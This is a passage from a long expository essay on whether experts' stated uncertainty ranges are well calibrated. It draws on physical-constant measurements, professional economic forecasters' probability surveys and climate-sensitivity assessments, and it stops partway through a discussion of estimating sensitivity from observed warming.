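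Experimenters can allow for an error shared by all their readings only if they think of it. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives two examples. At a particle collider near Geneva, nobody considered for the first five years that local trains might affect measurements of a particle's mass. Current leaking from the electric railway was flowing through the vacuum pipe and altering the collider's magnetic field. In 1996, a German laboratory measured the strength of gravity and got a result that differed from the accepted value by 50 times its stated error. It took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component.

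The statistician W. J. Youden had noticed the pattern long before. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, he wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by many times the error either had stated. A laboratory usually estimated its error from repeated readings under carefully controlled conditions, which could show how steady the apparatus was but not whether it was biased.

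### Stopping the search at agreement

Omitted errors explain why a stated range is too narrow, but they don't obviously explain why different methods would produce similar wrong values. In 1957, Birge looked back at eight results that six investigators had obtained using four entirely different methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He thought it unlikely that so many unrelated errors would all shift the results in the same direction by roughly the same amount.

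Birge's explanation was that a new precision experiment usually starts with many faults and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and removes faults until the result comes close to that value, and then stops.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without dishonesty. Suppose the accepted value is 17 km/s too low, and a new apparatus has three faults, which shift its result by +25, +12 and −18 km/s. The first result is 19 km/s too high. Removing the first fault makes it 6 km/s too low, and removing the second makes it 18 km/s too low. This is within 1 km/s of the accepted value, so the experimenter publishes. Both corrections were legitimate, but the third fault is still there and causes the whole remaining error. If the accepted value had been right, the experimenter would have kept looking, because the result would have been 18 km/s away from it.

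Physicists can prevent this by blinding the analysis. Someone outside the team adds a secret offset to the data, and the experimenters finish all their corrections before they learn the offset. They can't stop at the expected answer because they don't know whether they have reached it. Isaac describes how this was done at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. An outsider altered the rate of the clock that timed the particles, and six analysis groups each worked with a further hidden offset. The team removed the clock offset only after deciding to publish. However, blinding doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought of.

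### The electron charge after Millikan

The best-known story about stopping too soon concerns Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. He observed charged oil drops moving through air, so his calculation depended on the air's viscosity, its resistance to flow. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, reprint) recount that he used a faulty figure for the viscosity, which made his 1912 value wrong by 0.6%, three times its standard deviation. The error came to light only 15 years later.

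In a 1974 speech at the California Institute of Technology, the physicist Richard Feynman said that each new measurement of the electron's charge after Millikan's came out a little higher than the last, until the values settled well above Millikan's. He thought experimenters looked harder for reasons their result might be wrong when it was far above Millikan's than when it was close.

Feynman gave no figures in the speech, and the history only partly supports his account. Isaac also treats the oil-drop value as a case of measurements agreeing on a wrong answer, but attributes the correction to a different and more precise method, x-ray diffraction. A change of method should produce a jump, not the slow climb Feynman described. The faulty viscosity figure could also explain any agreement with Millikan without bias toward his result, because anyone who repeated his experiment with the same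 figure would have got roughly the same wrong charge, however hard they looked for other errors.

The two mechanisms should produce different patterns in a series of measurements. If each laboratory reported a value halfway between the accepted one and its own correct result, an error of 0.6% would shrink to 0.3%, then 0.15%, and so on. A shared error would keep the values about 0.6% off until somebody corrected it or changed the method. The speed-of-light series looks more like the second pattern, since the values stayed near 299,774 km/s and then jumped. Feynman may well have been right about how experimenters behave, but the steady climb he described is safer to treat as an illustration than as established history.

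### Jumps in other constants

Recommended values of other constants have moved in much the same way. The inverse of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, went from 137.0388 ± 0.0006 in 1963 to 137.0360 ± 0.0002 in 1969, a change of more than four times the two errors combined. The physicists who compiled the earlier value had discarded the wrong data. Bailey reports that the recommended value of the same constant jumped again between 2006 and 2010, this time by 6.5 standard deviations. A mistake in a theoretical calculation caused the second jump.

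*Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a chapter by the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that the recommended one-standard-deviation range for the speed of light excluded today's value for about 25 years. It reports similar results for Planck's constant, Avogadro's number, and the charge and mass of the electron. A one-standard-deviation range should miss the true value about a third of the time, so a single miss means little, but 25 years of misses suggest that successive recommendations contained the same error.

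Sometimes no one can explain why later measurements of a constant disagree with earlier ones. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements of a parameter in particle physics, all made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained the gap.

Narrowing was sometimes justified, though. By the time physicists began preparing to replace the recommended values of 1986, new data had made the uncertainties five to seven times smaller, and the values had moved by less than two of the 1986 standard deviations.

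### How often stated errors are too small

Famous failures are a biased sample, so Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. Each quantity had at least five independent measurements. He paired the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between the two values by their combined error:

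z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the values, and u₁ and u₂ are their stated errors. If the errors are independent, normal and correctly stated, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and should almost never exceed 5. Bailey also analysed 320 measurements of seven physical constants.

| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | z that covers 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
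| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

In medicine and physics, a range that should have covered about 95% of the differences covered only about 80%. The constants did worse than most, despite their importance. Much of the excess disagreement came from the gravitational constant, which is hard to measure, but the other six constants still had more extreme disagreements than normally distributed errors would produce.

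Bailey found that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well but greatly underestimate the chance of rare, large ones, so multiplying every stated error by the same factor would not solve the problem. He suggests that researchers catch many mistakes by checking whether results agree under different conditions, but miss some large errors because few of these checks are truly independent.

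In the comparisons between laboratories, participants measured the same sample without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. They therefore had no known value to stop at, yet they disagreed the most. This suggests that omitted errors alone are enough to make ranges too narrow. Stopping at agreement mostly hides the problem, because it removes disagreements that would have revealed it. Physics measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published far apart, which Bailey attributes to either expectations or common methods. He thinks physicists would disagree more often if expectations did not influence them.

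### When a wider range would have been better

If Birge had kept his central value in 1942 but used the 13.3 km/s spread of all of Pease and Pearson's readings as his standard deviation, his 80% range would have run from 299,759 to 299,793 km/s and just included today's value. This range would have been better calibrated, meaning that its stated probability would have been closer to its real chance of containing the true value. But colleagues might have complained that thousands of readings and several new methods had taught him very little.

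Deciding how much width to add is harder without hindsight. According to Isaac, the international guide to measurement uncertainty rejects large, arbitrary allowances for unknown errors and requires a justification for each part of the total. Such allowances can also be unnecessary, as when the 1951 reviewers raised Bergstrand's stated error from 0.25 to 2 km/s, although his value was within 0.25 km/s of today's. In *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, Grégis (2019) asks whether physicists should favour safety over precision when they evaluate uncertainty.

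Isaac mainly argues that precision helped expose the wrong value for the speed of light. Aslakson's radar measurements were so consistent with one another that he couldn't dismiss their disagreement with ground surveys as noise. If he had reported only a very wide total range, the conflict with Birge's value might have gone unnoticed. But he could report a small random error without claiming that his total error was equally small. A forecaster can likewise state how precisely the data fit a model and then give a wider range that allows for the model being wrong.

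Past errors can help estimate how much wider that range should be. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a model in which the true standard deviation is at least as large as the stated one and may be much larger. If unsuspected errors are about as large as recognized ones, the chance of missing by more than two stated standard deviations rises from 5% to about 25%, which roughly matches past physical and environmental measurements. For projections of population and energy use, unsuspected errors are about three times as large as recognized ones, which raises the chance of such a miss to almost half.

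## Economic forecasters: whether ranges narrow as the target year passes

A year's economic growth becomes known as the year passes, whereas a physical constant stays unknown until someone measures it well. In January, economists have no figures for the year ahead. By November they have official figures for most of it, so their forecast ranges should be much narrower even if they have learned nothing about how the economy works.

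Two long-running surveys let researchers check whether forecasters' ranges narrow as the target year passes. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990, with about 40 participants. The European Central Bank started a similar survey for the euro area in 1999 and receives about 55 replies a quarter. Both give participants a list of intervals, such as growth of 2 to 3% or 3 to 4%, and ask for the probability of each. Participants are anonymous but keep an identification number, so researchers can follow each one over time. They forecast the current year's growth and inflation once a quarter. Economists call these fixed-event forecasts because the target year stays the same while the forecast date changes.

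### How fast the range should narrow

The first reason for a range to narrow is the way annual growth is calculated. Annual growth compares a year's average output with the previous year's. Growth in the first quarter raises output in all four quarters, while growth in the fourth raises it in only one. Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, therefore treats annual growth as a weighted sum of quarterly growth rates, with weights of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the four quarters of the target year. Growth in the last three quarters of the previous year also counts, but forecasters already know it, at least roughly, by the target year's first survey.

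If the quarterly rates are independent and equally variable, the variance of a forecast is proportional to the sum of the squared weights on the quarters whose rates are still unknown.

| Survey | Quarters still unknown | Sum of squared weights | Width of range compared with first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4 | 1.88 | 100% |
| Second quarter | 3 | 0.88 | 68% |
| Third quarter | 2 | 0.31 | 41% |
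| Fourth quarter | 1 | 0.06 | 18% |

A forecaster who only filled in the published figures should therefore end the year with a range less than a fifth as wide as the one they gave at the start.

The second reason is that early figures can help forecasters predict the rest of the year. If strong growth tends to continue, a strong first quarter makes strong second and third quarters more likely. Clements found that at middle distances from the end of the year, the average US forecast had smaller errors than the arithmetic alone would predict, so forecasters do seem to use the figures to predict later quarters.

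### Manzan's learning model

*Are professional forecasters Bayesian?* (Manzan, 2021) combines the two effects in one model. In the first quarter, a forecaster gives a probability distribution with a mean and a precision (1 divided by the variance). Next quarter, the statistical agency publishes a new figure. The forecaster adds it to the part of the year already known and assumes the remaining quarters will look like the latest one. This gives a second estimate of the year's growth, which Manzan calls the signal. Its precision depends on how reliable the forecaster thinks the new figure is as a guide to the rest of the year.

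The forecaster then combines the old forecast with the signal by the usual rule for normal distributions, in which precisions add:

new mean = ρ × old mean + (1 − ρ) × signal

ρ = old precision / new precision

ρ is the weight on the prior. It equals 1 if the forecaster thinks the new figure is uninformative and approaches 0 if they think it is almost perfectly accurate. In a made-up example, a forecaster expects growth of 2% with a standard deviation of 0.8 and then receives a signal of 3%. If their new standard deviation is 0.6, their precision has risen from 1.56 to 2.78, so ρ is 1.56/2.78, or 0.56, and the new mean should be 2.4%.

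A signal's precision can't be negative, so in this model ρ can't exceed 1. If the forecaster's standard deviation had risen to 1.0 instead, ρ would be 1.56. The formula would then give the signal a negative weight and put the new mean at 1.4%, further from the news than the old mean. Manzan treats any ρ above 1 as a departure from Bayesian learning.

He calculates ρ from the variances alone. To get a variance from a set of interval probabilities, he places each probability at the midpoint of its interval and subtracts a small correction for the grouping. He doesn't check whether the means moved by the amount that ρ implies, so his results concern the width of the forecasts, not their location. In a 2011 study, he had estimated the weights from point forecasts and found that they differed a good deal between forecasters.

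### Forecasters who became less certain

Manzan followed 32 US forecasters from 1992 to 2013 and 35 euro-area forecasters from 1999 to 2013. For most of them, average precision rose towards the end of the year. It rose steadily for growth, but for inflation it stayed about the same for three quarters and rose markedly only in the fourth. Yet in many individual quarters ρ was above 1. Using a statistical test described below, he rejected Bayesian learning for 45% of US forecasters on growth and 62% on inflation. In the euro area, he rejected it for 74% on growth and 77% on inflation.

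The fourth quarter of 2003 is an example of rising uncertainty. On 30 October, the US government announced that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 7.2% in the third quarter, the fastest since 1984. The average forecast for the year rose from 2.43% to 2.99%. The standard deviation of the averaged distribution fell from 0.80 to 0.68, as the model predicts, but 13 of the 20 people who answered both surveys gave a wider distribution the second time. The averaged distribution also includes the disagreement between forecasters, so it can narrow when their forecasts move closer together, even if most of them have become less sure.

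Some of this widening came from the questionnaire. Four of the 20 had put 100% on growth between 2% and 3%, and after the news they moved some of that probability to the next interval. Manzan points out that such a person might first have thought any value from 2% to 3% was equally likely, and then any value from 2.5% to 3.5%. The belief is as wide as before, with a variance of 0.08, but the person now has to report 50% in each of two intervals. Manzan's formula gives a variance of 0.17 for that answer and can't give a positive variance for the earlier answer.

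The euro-area survey of early 2009 had a worse problem because its lowest interval was "below −1%", and forecasters put about 70% of their probability there on average. The next survey added intervals down to −6%, and forecasters spread out their answers. Uncertainty therefore appeared to jump between the two surveys, but forecasters had no way to express it in the first. Manzan corrected for this by rebuilding the cut-off distributions around each person's point forecast.

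After the correction, two things still predicted a high ρ: a forecast concentrated in few intervals the quarter before, which fits the rounding explanation, and a surprising new figure. In the US inflation data, a figure one standard deviation above what a forecaster had expected raised ρ by about 0.97, and a figure equally far below raised it by 0.38. However, a large group of forecasters hardly reacted to surprises.

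Widening a range after a surprise can be reasonable. Manzan's model rules it out only because it assumes normal distributions and a known noise level. A forecaster who is unsure how volatile the economy is should become less certain after a figure that seemed very unlikely. Manzan cites similar theories, in which unexpected news makes people doubt the model they were using. Despite his rejection rates, he concludes that forecasters generally update in a Bayesian way, and that the exceptions arise mostly because they underestimate uncertainty early on.

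Another possible explanation is that forecasters answer carelessly. Manzan cites a survey of the US participants in which 17 said they produced probability distributions only to answer the forecasting survey, and just 8 said they used them in their own analysis. But careless answers alone would not explain why ρ rises after surprises.

### Why the efficiency test fails for variances

The high rejection rates came from a test that economists designed for point forecasts. The basic version compares outcomes with forecasts by fitting a line:

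outcome = α + β × forecast + error

If the forecaster has used all the available information, α should be 0 and β should be 1. If they differ from these values, someone could improve the forecasts with a simple formula. Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann extended the test to a series of forecasts of one outcome by entering the first forecast and each later revision into the equation separately. The coefficient on each should be 1, because revisions of a good point forecast are unpredictable. If a forecaster knew in January that they would raise their forecast in April, they should have raised it in January.

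Nobody observes the "true" variance of a year's growth, so Manzan used the forecaster's own fourth-quarter precision as the outcome. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2025), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, show why this doesn't work. The first-quarter precision plus the two revisions that follow simply add up to the third-quarter precision. With α at 0 and every coefficient at 1, the equation becomes

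fourth-quarter precision = third-quarter precision + error

where the error averages zero. A forecaster passes only if their precision doesn't rise, on average, between the last two surveys. But Bayesian learning predicts that it will rise whenever the news is informative. Revisions of a variance are supposed to be predictable, because a forecaster knows in January that they will be more certain in October. The test therefore penalizes exactly the behaviour that Manzan was looking for.

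Even if α is allowed to differ from 0, the test would, with enough data, reject a forecaster who had made no mistake. Clements and colleagues consider an imaginary economy in which a share b of one period's growth carries over to the next, and a large shock makes the next period more volatile, with strength a. They show that plotting a perfect forecaster's short-range variance against their long-range variance gives a slope below 1. In this model the slope is a / (a + b²), so if a and b are both 0.5, it is 0.67.

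### Testing only for a decline

Clements and colleagues replace the efficiency test with two tests of monotonicity, which check whether a quantity moves in only one direction. Both adapt methods that Patton and Timmermann developed for point forecasts. For each forecaster, one test averages the change in variance across many target years from the first quarter to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third to the fourth. None of the three averages should be positive. A forecaster fails only if at least one average is too far above zero to be easily explained by chance, so a forecaster can widen the range in a particular year and still pass.

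The other test compares the sizes of revisions. If the variance keeps falling, the change from the first quarter to the fourth should be at least as large as the change from the second to the fourth, which should be at least as large as the change from the third to the fourth. The test squares these changes and averages them over the years.

They applied the old and new tests to US forecasts from 1992 to 2019 and euro-area forecasts from 1999 to 2019. The table uses Manzan's measure of variance and covers people who answered all four surveys in at least seven years. It shows how many of them each test rejected the null hypothesis for at the 10% level.

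| Forecast | People | Efficiency test | Average variance | Size of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US growth | 37 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| US inflation | 36 | 29 | 2 | 3 |
| Euro-area growth | 42 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Euro-area inflation | 44 or 45 | 37 | 0 | 2 |
| Euro-area unemployment | 39 | 33 | 1 | 4 |

The efficiency test gives about the same high rejection rates as in Manzan's paper, so the different conclusion comes from the tests, not the data. Two other measures of width, including the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, gave similar results. The highest rejection rate for any combination was 17% in the US and 14% in the euro area. Even if every forecaster's variance stayed flat, a test at the 10% level could reject up to about a tenth of them by chance.

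The criticism of the efficiency test seems decisive, though Clements and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't affect Manzan's findings about surprises and narrow forecasts. Their claim to have found strong evidence for Bayesian learning is harder to accept in full. They concede that the tests probably have little power for individuals, since some forecasters contribute only seven years, and a test with little power will rarely reject anyone. A more basic limitation is that someone who copied their January distribution into every later survey would pass both tests, because the average changes in their variance would be exactly zero. The results are good evidence that forecasters don't systematically become less certain during the year. The plotted averages generally fall, but the tests can't distinguish a proper decline from a range that hardly narrows.

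### Whether the decline is large enough

Judging the size of the decline requires comparing stated uncertainty with actual errors. Clements did this in his earlier paper, using US surveys from 1981 to 2010 and forecasts made up to two years ahead. He measured stated uncertainty by the average standard deviation of the individual distributions, and actual uncertainty by the standard deviation of the errors in the average forecast.

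Forecasters were overconfident about growth more than a year ahead and underconfident about both growth and inflation within the target year. By the fourth-quarter survey, actual errors had fallen to 18% of their two-year-ahead level for growth and 25% for inflation, close to the 15% expected given how many quarters were already known. Stated uncertainty fell much less. Fourth-quarter growth forecasts implied a 95% range of plus or minus one percentage point, when about half that would have been enough.

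When the target year was still far off, forecasters' stated uncertainty about inflation roughly matched the actual uncertainty. By the first quarter of the target year, stated uncertainty was about twice as large as it should have been, and by the fourth quarter about two and a half times. Most of the gap had therefore opened before any of the year's own figures came out. The 50% ranges that Clements centred on the fourth-quarter inflation forecasts contained the outcome 90% of the time.

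These forecasters narrowed their ranges, but the ranges were still too wide at the end, and those for growth had been too narrow at the start. Clements suggests that forecasters may not realize how much of the annual figure the early quarters determine. A quarter's published figure is strong evidence about the year, so this would fit the card experiments in which Augenblick and colleagues found that people underreact to strong evidence. The questionnaire may also have contributed. According to Manzan, the US survey used intervals two percentage points wide for part of the 1980s, and later research found that wide intervals make uncertainty look larger than it is.

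The evidence for overconfidence at long range is weaker than the evidence for underconfidence near the end of the target year. When Clements left out the surveys after 2006, the actual errors in long-range growth forecasts became much smaller, while stated uncertainty hardly changed. The 2008 financial crisis therefore accounts for some of the overconfidence. Forecasters still overstated their uncertainty within the year. *Forecast Uncertainty- Ex Ante and Ex Post* (Clements, 2014), the published version of the study, reports the same contrast between long and short horizons.

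The width of a forecaster's range also seems to be partly a personal habit. Manzan found that forecasters who were more uncertain than their colleagues in one quarter tended to remain so in the next, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81 between the first and second quarters. Clements found little sign that forecasters who gave narrow ranges were more accurate. At longer horizons, the more confident inflation forecasters may have been less accurate.

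### Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty

Clements could judge the forecasters only because he had decades of outcomes. The comparison of movement with the fall in uncertainty, which Augenblick and Rabin devised, needs only the forecasts themselves. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the uncertainty is p(1 − p). If the next probability is q, a little algebra shows why the two should be equal on average:

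(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian's next probability must equal the present one on average, because otherwise they should already have revised it. The right side therefore averages zero, and so does the left, whatever kind of news arrives.

A belief that starts at 0.5 has an uncertainty of 0.25. Once the answer is known, the uncertainty is zero, so the squared changes in the belief should add up to 0.25 on average. A forecaster who says 0.5 until the last day and then learns the answer makes one change of 0.5, and its square is 0.25. If a forecaster instead goes from 0.5 to 1 in five steps of 0.1, the squared changes add up to 0.05.

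The second forecaster may still be rational, as in the earlier example of the politician who avoids a gaffe. If a belief starts at 0.5 and at each step either rises by 0.1 or drops to zero, it reaches 1 half the time, and its squared changes then add up to 0.05. The other half of the time it drops to zero on the way, and the squared changes add up to 0.45 on average. The overall average is 0.25, as expected for a rational forecaster, so one smooth rise doesn't prove underreaction.

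Large swings can count heavily against a forecaster even on a single path. A Bayesian's movement is never negative and should average 0.25, so it can reach 5 in at most one case in twenty. Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold from 5 to about 2.07. A belief that goes from 0.5 to 0.9, down to 0.1, back to 0.9 and down to 0.1 accumulates 2.08, which would happen with a Bayesian less than 5% of the time. For their main test, which pools many questions, Augenblick and Rabin recommend data with a total movement of at least 3, or roughly a dozen resolved questions that began at 0.5.

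Researchers could apply the same comparison to the economic surveys. In late 2003, the average US growth forecast moved by 0.56 points, or 0.31 when squared, while the variance of the averaged distribution fell by 0.18. Repeating this calculation for each forecaster over many years would test the size of the revisions as well as their direction, but neither Manzan nor Clements and colleagues do this. The test requires the full distributions because, as Augenblick and Rabin prove, no series of point forecasts can be ruled out as too volatile to come from a Bayesian without some information about the variance, or at least about the possible outcomes.

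The test cannot detect when a forecaster ignores a piece of news. The forecaster passes because their beliefs neither move nor become more certain, just as if they had never received the news. Only a comparison with what the forecaster could have known would show whether an unchanged range should have narrowed.

In the geopolitical forecasting tournament, movement exceeded the gain in certainty by about 20%, and this excess was partly a stable personal trait. Among people who made more than the average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they could explain the whole excess only if their standard deviation were about 13 percentage points for a belief near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible.

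Augenblick and Rabin found the opposite fault in a computer program. The baseball website FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, based on past games in similar situations. Over 11,753 games, its probabilities moved about 7% less than they should have. On the betting exchange Betfair, prices for about 286,000 sporting events moved only about 5% too much, after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Errors that offset each other can produce a figure this small, such as the early overreaction and late underreaction in the betting prices that Augenblick and colleagues studied.

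## Climate sensitivity: forty years of nearly the same range

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth's surface would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. Economists can check a forecast soon after the year ends, but climate scientists cannot yet check their estimates of sensitivity this way. The concentration of carbon dioxide was about 280 parts per million before industrialization and about 408 in 2018, so it has not doubled yet. Even after a doubling, the extra heat would take decades to spread through the deep ocean (Hausfather, 2018, *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*). Scientists therefore have to infer the sensitivity from models, the warming so far, and the Earth's distant past.

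### The published ranges

In 1979, about ten scientists led by Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology met at Woods Hole to assess what was known. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), put the most probable warming near 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C. They had results from only two climate models. According to RealClimate (2006), a website run by climate scientists, one model warmed by about 2°C and the other by about 4°C, and the group added half a degree at each end. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, then adopted the range.

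| Year | Assessment | Range (°C) | Meaning given to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5 to 4.5 | No probability attached |
| 1990, 1995, 2001 | First three IPCC reports | 1.5 to 4.5 | Same numbers carried forward |
| 2007 | Fourth IPCC report | 2 to 4.5 | "Likely", at least a 66% chance |
| 2013 | Fifth IPCC report | 1.5 to 4.5 | "Likely" |
| 2021 | Sixth IPCC report | 2.5 to 4 | "Likely"; 2 to 5 is "very likely", at least 90% |

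The range narrowed in 2007 and widened again in 2013. *Call Off the Quest* (2007), a commentary from the time, noted that the narrower range still left a one-in-three chance of a value outside it. Then new studies based on the measured warming since the 19th century began to give lower values. One of the most influential, by Alexander Otto and colleagues in 2013, put the sensitivity between 1.2 and 3.9°C, with a best estimate of 2°C. Gavin Schmidt writes in *Climate Sensitivity* (2020) that the IPCC widened its range because nobody could yet explain in numbers why these estimates were lower than the others. Forecasters should widen their range when a surprising result casts doubt on the model.

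The 2013 report also dropped the IPCC's best estimate. In a discussion that Pearce (2013) published, one participant objected that a range alone doesn't show how the probability is spread within it.

The 2013 range was the same as the 1979 range, but it reflected more knowledge. In older statistics, a "probable error" gives a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value. Charney's group may not have used the term so strictly, and later scientists read their report as giving no probability at all. If the group did mean 50%, and the distribution is normal, their standard deviation was 2.2°C. A 66% range with the same ends implies a standard deviation of 1.6°C, so under these assumptions the uncertainty had fallen by almost 30%.

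Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Hausfather that Charney's range was far too narrow for what the group knew in 1979. He argues that scientists have since learned more about the climate, but also more about how uncertain they had been, which has largely hidden their progress. On this view, Charney's range resembles Birge's for the speed of light, except that Charney's group was lucky in where it put the centre.

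### Whether scientists were anchored to the old numbers

Scientists may have kept the range because it was already there. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues developed a version of this idea in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998). In *Boundary Objects*, Lahn summarizes their argument as a history of what the number meant.

Modellers first used climate sensitivity to compare their models. They doubled the carbon dioxide in each model and recorded the warming. When they began writing assessments for governments, they needed a short way to convey how much warming to expect, and they used the spread of the models' results. In 1995, the IPCC's chair, Bert Bolin, a former member of Charney's group, presented the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C as a key message to the first UN climate conference, in Berlin. By then politicians understood climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the Earth,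 and their interest gave scientists a new reason to estimate it as one.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues used "anchor" to mean a number that let modellers, other scientists and policymakers work together without agreeing on exactly what it meant, which differs from the anchor in the psychology experiments. Stable numbers are useful for that purpose, so assessment authors might have been reluctant to change the range, but this doesn't show that they misjudged the evidence.

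A rough check is to compare how far the centre moved with how much the range narrowed. If the Charney range and the 2021 range are both 66% ranges of normal distributions, the standard deviation fell from about 1.6 to 0.8°C. Evidence that narrows the range that much should typically shift a Bayesian's central estimate by about 1.4°C in either direction. The midpoint moved by only 0.25°C, and a shift that small would happen by chance about one time in seven. The history is therefore compatible with anchoring, but one revision of a single quantity can't establish much.

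Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, examined 12 models used for the IPCC's 2007 report. Models in which clouds amplified warming strongly tended to have weaker amplification from water vapour and from melting ice and snow. The models' results implied a 95% range for climate sensitivity of 2.1 to 5.5°C. When Huybers removed this offsetting, the range widened to 1.9 to 8.0°C. The offsetting may reflect real physics, but it could also arise if modellers adjusted their models until the overall sensitivity looked reasonable, as Birge thought experimenters did with the speed of light.

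If modellers did feel such a pull, it didn't stop them from publishing models with high sensitivities. About 35% of the models prepared for the 2021 report had sensitivities above 4.5°C, and 18% were above 5°C. Gavin Schmidt thinks it was probably a fortunate coincidence that previous generations had stayed within the IPCC's range, since the spread of a set of models isn't a probability distribution. The IPCC also changed its range in three successive reports after 2001. Anchoring may well have helped to keep the range fixed until then, but it doesn't explain the later changes well.

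### The feedback formula

A different explanation is that the mathematics of the climate system makes the range hard to narrow. Doubled carbon dioxide would by itself warm the surface by about 1.2°C, but that warming has knock-on effects, called feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, in ways that scientists find hard to predict.

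Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, assume that the feedbacks add warming in proportion to the total. If S is the total warming and f is the share of it that comes from feedbacks, then

S = 1.2 + f × S

which rearranges to

S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

With f at 0.65, S is 3.4°C. Reducing f by 0.15 lowers S by 1.0°C, to 2.4°C, but increasing f by the same amount raises S by 2.6°C, to 6.0°C. Symmetric uncertainty about feedbacks therefore produces skewed uncertainty about warming, with a long tail of high values.

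Roe and Baker give f a normal distribution. As a typical case from studies of climate models, they use a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. They conclude that foreseeable progress in understanding the feedbacks won't narrow the range for S by much, and suggest this is a likely reason the range had changed so little in three decades. The table applies their formula to four levels of uncertainty about f, keeping the mean at 0.65.

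| Standard deviation of f | 80% range for S (°C) | Chance of S above 4.5°C | Chance of S from 4.5 to 8°C | Chance of S above 8°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.0 to 12.8 | 34% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 2.3 to 6.5 | 26% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 2.5 to 5.4 | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| 0.065 | 2.8 to 4.5 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |

The last column includes the small chance that f is 1 or more, which would mean unlimited warming. Roe and Baker regard that case as unphysical.

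Halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 cuts the chance of more than 4.5°C from 26% to 10% and the width of the 80% range from 4.2°C to 1.7°C. By these measures, better knowledge of the feedbacks helps a great deal.

Roe and Baker reached the opposite conclusion because they concentrated on the chance that S lies between 4.5 and 8°C, just above the IPCC's range. That chance hardly changes in the first three rows of the table. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, call the result a mathematical artefact. When a distribution is very narrow, almost none of it reaches an interval somewhat above its centre. When it is very wide, most of it lies beyond the interval or far below it. As the distribution widens, the probability of falling in the interval therefore rises, levels off and then falls. Roe and Baker were looking at the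 level part, which would appear whatever quantity was being estimated.

Using the standard deviation and other ordinary measures of spread, Hannart and colleagues found that uncertainty about S shrinks roughly in proportion to uncertainty about f, and somewhat faster when the uncertainty is large. Near f = 0.65, each 0.01 of uncertainty about f produces about 0.1°C of uncertainty about S. They also estimated that the standard deviation of f across models was already about 0.09, low enough that narrowing it further would reduce uncertainty about S even by Roe and Baker's measure.

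The objection succeeds, but the formula still matters because shifting the estimate of f changes the width of the range for S. Suppose research cuts the standard deviation of f from 0.13 to 0.10 and raises its mean from 0.65 to 0.70. The 80% range for S then moves from 2.3–6.5°C to 2.8–7.0°C. The range is still 4.2°C wide, even though the uncertainty about the feedbacks has fallen by almost a quarter.

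Because of the formula, progress at the low end also looks smaller in degrees than in terms of feedbacks. The old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C corresponds to f values of 0.20 to 0.73, and the 2007 range to values of 0.40 to 0.73. Raising the bottom of the range by half a degree therefore narrowed it by a sixth in degrees but by three-eighths in f. The 2021 range, with f values of 0.52 to 0.70, is half as wide as the original in degrees and about a third as wide in f. This doesn't explain why the range didn't change from 1979 to 2001, since it was the same on both scales throughout that period.

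### Why observed warming is weak evidence

The world has warmed by more than 1°C while carbon dioxide has risen, so one might expect the sensitivity to follow from simple division. The calculation needs two other quantities. One is the forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. The other is the imbalance that remains, which is the rate at which the planet, mainly the ocean, is still taking up heat. The estimate is then

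sensitivity = forcing from doubled CO₂ × observed warming / (forcing so far − heat uptake)

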